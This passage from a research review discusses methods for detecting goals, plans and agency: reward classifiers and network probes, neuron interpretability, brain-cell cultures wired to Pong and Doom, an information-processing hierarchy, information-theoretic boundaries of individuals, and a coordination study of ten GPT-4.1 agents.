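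G = P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense) = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 0.8 gives a G of 4.

In decision processes with ten states, a classifier could tell policies optimised for some reward from random ones, largely because random policies stayed in the same state more often. Distinguishing sparse from dense rewards was too hard there, but it worked in a taxi game with 500 states. However, when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of each policy's moves so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifier's rating barely changed.

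Researchers trained some copies of the language model Llama-2-7B to predict one random token in each text and others to predict every token. They then trained a classifier on these copies' activations and tested it on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. The classifier correctly ranked the one-token copies as the most "sparse", followed by the ten-token copies and then the copies trained to predict every token.

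This does not show that the classifier detects goals. The error on a random token, averaged over many texts, equals the error on all tokens, so every copy was learning the same task. The sparse ones received a noisier signal, and the classifier may have detected that noise. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may reflect the training process, and that there is no agreed set of goal-directed systems to check it against.

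Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a network. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal states, and so can one system at different times, so a probe that works in one case may fail in another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse that looks for something yellow may be pursuing cheese without any internal state that stands for cheese.

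To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether a probe could identify a network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance. But these networks only classified points and did not steer towards anything, and the probe read raw weights instead of activity. In a network with hidden units, reordering those units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. The Sokoban results are more favourable because Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and connecting weights in four other separately trained networks. All four had the same architecture, however, so the objection still applies to a probe moved from one architecture to another.

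### Does the goal have a name?

Most of these methods assume that a system stores its goal or plan in a form the researcher can already describe. The map probe for GPT-OSS-20B could identify a wall or a goal square, but it had no category for a key, so it could not have shown whether the useless key had become a goal.

Unsupervised methods find structure in a network first and name what it represents afterwards. Anthropic (2025) describes identifying *features*, the building blocks of a model's computation, and then tracing the circuits that connect them. Researchers have often used a second network to extract features because they believed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main function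 when their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) also found that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time.

Cleaner units make it easier to look for a goal that nobody thought to list, but someone still has to recognise it. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of their network's 96 channels, even though they knew all the rules of the game it played. Those 21 were among the 37 channels that mattered less for solving levels but still had a non-negligible effect.

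### When the search finds nothing

A probe may find no plan because there is none, because the researcher looked in the wrong layer or at the wrong moment, or because the plan takes an unexpected form. A language model's plan might be in the reasoning it writes out, in which case editing that text would be a better test than changing the model's activations. To judge a negative result, the researcher can run the same search on a comparable network with a known plan. If the search misses that plan too, the negative result is only weak evidence that the original network has no plan.

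Even a true absence of plans would not rule out a goal. *E. coli* climbs a chemical gradient without a map or stored route, so a probe for the food's location would find nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice, in which brain activity tracked progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal. Searching that activity for the goal itself could have missed what was guiding the mice.

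The basic procedure suits an unfamiliar architecture fairly well because it requires no language and the labels can come from what the system later does. But it requires access to the internal activity, and the Sokoban researchers had two advantages that may not be available with other systems. Their network's layers have the same layout as the board, so they knew where to look for information about each square. They also knew when to look, which matters because the plan can change several times before a single move.

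An experimenter could look for goals by slightly changing one internal quantity, without trying to name it, and recording which outcomes shift over the following seconds, hours or days. If the system restores an outcome by another route, that outcome may be a goal. If the system instead steers reliably towards a different outcome after the change, the quantity may be part of how it stores the goal, even if no human concept matches that quantity.

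## Neural cultures and groups of AI agents: deciding what counts as one system

Most tests for agency take the system's boundary for granted. A researcher who changes one quantity inside a neural network already knows where the network ends, a mouse has a body, and a program has a list of inputs and outputs. The boundary is less obvious when living brain cells share a circuit with a computer, or when ten language models work on one task without access to each other.

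### Neurons connected to Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew mouse and human brain cells on electrode-covered chips and connected them to the game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a ball (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*). Each chip carried roughly a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an analysis of the experiment's ethics.

Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The electrode used indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another part moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

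The cells received no food or other reward for hitting the ball. The researchers relied on the *free energy principle*, the theory that self-organising systems act to make their sensory input less surprising. If the theory is right, cultures should learn to avoid misses, because misses bring unpredictable input.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies after the first 5 minutes? |
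|---|---|---|
| Mouse cells | 101 | Yes |
| Human cells | 138 | Yes |
| Cells with no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| A simulation driven by random noise | 38 | No |

The human cells started out worse than most of the controls and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cells. The simulation moved the paddle more than any other group, but this didn't improve its performance, so extra movement doesn't explain the improvement.

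A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Only cultures that received the regular and random stimulation improved significantly during a session. Cultures that got silence after a miss still outperformed cultures whose ball bounced and carried on. Performance did not improve significantly from day to day over three days, so whatever the cultures learned may not have lasted.

These results fit two goals, hitting the ball and avoiding random stimulation, because every hit achieved both. An experimenter could separate them by delivering the random stimulation after hits instead of misses. A culture that avoids random stimulation should then learn to miss. Even this result would have a simpler explanation. Random stimulation may disrupt the pattern of activity before it, while regular stimulation leaves the pattern intact. Patterns that happen to avoid disruption would then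 survive without the culture pursuing anything.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and his co-authors proposed that the cultures met a formal definition of sentience, being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) disputed the central claim that a single layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior". When the study appeared, an expert commenting for the Science Media Centre had called the results interesting and important, but described them as simple circuit responses.

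In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. In their theory, "surprise" measures how improbable an input is, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They accepted that their introduction had left out some relevant earlier work, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

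The reply clarifies the claim but also makes it much weaker, since even *E. coli* seems to meet the same definition. Most readers take sentience to mean a capacity for feeling, which the experiment did not test. Neither side's choice of words changes the evidence that the cultures' play improved, or shows what goal, if any, the cultures had.

### Are the cells learning, or the software?

A neural culture can play a game only through software that converts the game into electrical pulses and the culture's activity into moves. If that software also learns, an improvement in play could come from the culture, the software, or both.

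Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, avoided this problem by keeping the software fixed during each trial. Many of them work for Cortical Labs, which makes the hardware. They connected 26 cultures to a simulated 6-by-6 grid. A signal indicated where the smell of food was strongest (ahead, left, or right/behind), and the culture's activity determined whether to move forward or turn. With the best settings, agreement between the signal and the action increased over five short episodes. Agreement hardly changed over the episodes when the researchers scrambled which region controlled which action, or used a chip without cells.

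The result depended heavily on the settings. Of 1,296 combinations of pulse strength, rate and timing, the researchers selected 64 for further testing and found 12 that worked consistently. Testing on different cultures makes luck a less likely explanation, though the researchers had still picked those 12 for their good results. With the worst settings, agreement between signal and action fell over time. An experimenter who tried only one combination would probably have concluded that the cultures could not learn the task.

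A demonstration with the shooting game Doom combined neurons with a learning algorithm. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the combination did better than the algorithm alone. But in Buntz (2026), *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Sean Cole, the researcher who built the demonstration, warns that the decoding software "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that the software itself may learn to play the game.

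Buntz then tested the software without any neurons, in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (2026). In the main set of 451 episodes, the player passed a chosen score in 27 per cent of episodes with the usual signal, 7 per cent with random noise in its place and 8 per cent with no signal. This shows that the software used the signal. Because the signal helped even with no neurons present, such a test can't establish that neurons learn. A better test would be to freeze the software partway through and check whether a live culture continued to improve.

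### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) define three classes of system based on how a system changes its input rather than what it achieves. They write I for the input, R for the output and ε for random error.

| Class | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The system only scales its input. The scale α may change, but not because of the input. |
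| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | The system transforms its input irreversibly and may have a memory, but the transformation T stays fixed. |
| III | R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) | Each output can change how the system transforms its next input. |

Suppose a sensor multiplies the size of its input by a gain g and ignores whether the input is positive or negative. After each output R, it adjusts the gain:

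g_{t+1} = g_t + (1 − R_t) / 4

If the input stays at 2 and g starts at 1, the outputs are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1. The sensor's own outputs have changed how it responds, so it fits Class III.

Kagan and colleagues simulate one device for each class. The first is a switch whose gain alternates on a fixed schedule. They call it a thermostat, although it does not respond to temperature. The second is a *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The third is a memristor that also adjusts the strength and offset of its input based on its recent activity.

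They compare the devices with two measures. The first fits a straight line to the input and output over four-second windows:

output ≈ m × input + b

If the gain m or the baseline b changes from window to window, the device may be adapting. The second measure is how long the output takes to change sign after the input does. The switch had no delay, and the ordinary memristor had a small, constant one. The adaptive memristor's delay grew steadily, and its gain and baseline also drifted.

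The first measure can mislead because the researchers' input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, and some fixed devices respond differently to fast and slow signals. For example, a simple electrical filter, which they place in Class II, might start to block signals at around one cycle a second. The part of its output that moves in step with the input would then fall from 99 per cent of the input's size to 1 per cent, though its rule never changed. The delay measure is safer because its input repeats at a constant rate, but a slow memory could still look like adaptation if the recording were too short.

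Class III membership is meant to be necessary for agency because, on this view, an agent must be able to change how it handles information based on what it has done. It isn't sufficient, because a system can adapt without seeking anything in its surroundings. The adaptive memristor changes its own sensitivity, but it has no task, and Kagan and colleagues state that it does not learn.

The line between Classes II and III depends on what an observer counts as part of the rule, as with a language model's context in the adaptation test. An observer can treat the sensor's g as part of a changing rule or as a stored state that changes under a fixed rule. The same is true of the memristors. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because a fixed law governs its changing internal state, but fixed laws also govern the extra quantities in the adaptive memristor. They list recurrent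 neural networks under Class III, though a trained one, such as the Sokoban player, usually has fixed weights and a changing internal state. Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on a frame. Kagan and colleagues reject this view because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, but their own classification still needs an observer to separate states from rules.

### Finding a boundary by prediction

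The hierarchy starts with a system that someone has already picked out. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) try to find the system's boundary. They define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and distinguish organismal, colonial and driven forms, which differ in how much they depend on their environment and on inherited information.

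*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* gives a simple form of the criterion. A group of variables is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding any other variable makes the prediction worse. *Mutual information* measures such predictions by how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

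Three lights, A, B and C, each start on or off at random. At every step, A and B swap states, and a coin toss sets C. The table shows how much each group's present state predicts about its future state.

| Group | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 of 1 bit | 1 of 1 bit |
| B alone | 0 of 1 bit | 1 of 1 bit |
| A and B | 2 of 2 bits | 2 of 2 bits |
| A, B and C | 2 of 3 bits | 2 of 3 bits |

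Lights A and B swap states at every step. Over a single step, they form one individual together, because neither light's current state predicts its own next state, but the two states together predict both. Adding C lowers the share of the group's next state that can be predicted from 100 to 67 per cent. An observer who looks only at every second step sees A and B keep their states, and so finds two individuals instead of one. An observer who records only how many of the two lights are on gets a number that never changes, and so can't detect the swapping.

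The measure of prediction matters too. Adding C lowers the share of the future that the group predicts but leaves the number of bits it predicts at 2, so an observer who counted only bits would have no reason to leave C out.

*Community First Theory* describes a similar change in small communities of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Early on, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the middle phase, 27 per cent had futures that depended almost entirely on themselves. The coupling partly returned before the next division. Each cell had a membrane throughout, so someone looking through a microscope would probably have drawn the same boundaries at every stage.

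Someone also has to choose the variables first, and anything nobody measured can't be part of the system or its environment. The 2014 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* begins with "a set of consistent measurements over time". There are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, according to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*. That makes 6 ways for the three lights and more than a million for 20 variables.

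Interventions provide another way to decide where one system ends and another begins. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) considers two copies of the same pattern. They contain the same information, but disturbing one changes only that copy's future, so they count as separate individuals. The method still uses a threshold, but it varies the threshold and records the range over which a split persists. A split that persists over a wide range depends less on the choice of threshold.

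### Ten language models guess a number

Groups of AI agents raise the same question about boundaries. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

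The agents usually fail if they all behave identically. For example, if all ten name the same number, their total is a multiple of ten and can never equal a target of 203. They need to differ in ways that complement each other.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with details such as a name, an occupation and personal values. In the third, agents received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

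The main measure compares the group with its members. V is the group's error, the total minus the target, and X_k is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Here I stands for mutual information. Suppose the group's current error provides 0.6 bits about its next error and each agent's guess provides 0.05 bits. The score is 0.6 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the group's current error predicts something that the separate guesses do not. If each guess provides 0.07 bits, the score is −0.1. The score can be negative even in a well-integrated group, because it subtracts information shared by all ten agents once for each agent.

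Riedl also measured how well pairs of agents jointly predict their own future, and how well sets of three predict the group's next error. As controls, he shuffled which agent had made which guess and, separately, kept each agent's sequence of guesses but shifted it in time so that the sequences no longer lined up with one another.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
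| Group error predicts more than the separate guesses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sets of three agents predict the next group error | No | No | Yes |
| A third agent adds to the best pair's prediction | Slightly | No | No |

The prompt clearly changed how the agents' guesses related to the group's error, but success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither information shared between agents nor information available only from the agents in combination predicted success by itself, though groups that had both did better.

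The evidence for any particular group is also weak. On the main measure, only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Combining all the p-values gave a highly significant result, which suggests a slight tendency across many groups. Investigators can therefore use the method to support a claim about groups prompted in a certain way, but usually not to determine whether a particular group is one system.

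### Where the human choice goes

Unlike a test that starts from a fixed boundary, the information measures can give an observer reason to revise the boundary they first chose. But the observer must still choose the variables, resolution and timescale. In his main analysis, Riedl reduced each guess to one of two values, high or low, and predicted one round ahead. He repeated parts of the analysis with three values, a different summary of the group and a longer time lag, and still found signs of integration. Such checks make the choices less arbitrary, though they cover only the alternatives tested.

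With an unfamiliar system, an investigator could start with many recorded quantities and a wide range of time steps, and look for boundaries that keep reappearing. The investigator should then test those boundaries by intervening on the system, since two parts can change together just because they receive the same input. For example, ten language models that all read "too high" may lower their guesses at once without influencing one another in that round.

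### Integration without a goal

Lights A and B are as integrated as two parts can be, but they have no apparent goal. If someone stops them from swapping, nothing in the pair makes them start again. Riedl also warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from these measures, since very simple systems can produce the same kind of structure. Integration alone is therefore evidence that several parts may form one system, but not that the system is an agent.

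Stable behaviour doesn't show that a system has a goal either. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If an observer attributes agency to anything that seems to have a preferred state, the term no longer distinguishes a norm the system generates from a function someone else assigns to it. They reserve "agency" for systems that maintain their own organisation and also adjust how they interact with their environment in anticipation of what may happen. Like Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, this would exclude many artificial systems that pursue a goal their designers chose.

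In Riedl's game, each agent's instructions specified the goal, and the measure of group error used the same target. An experimenter could test for correction by fixing one agent's guess far too high and watching whether the others bring the total back. But ten heaters in one room, each with its own thermostat, would pass a similar test. If one heater stuck on, the others would cut back and the room would stay near 20 degrees, even though each heater responds only to the temperature. Better evidence of a group-level goal would be an outcome that the group restores after a disturbance but that no member pursues when tested alone.
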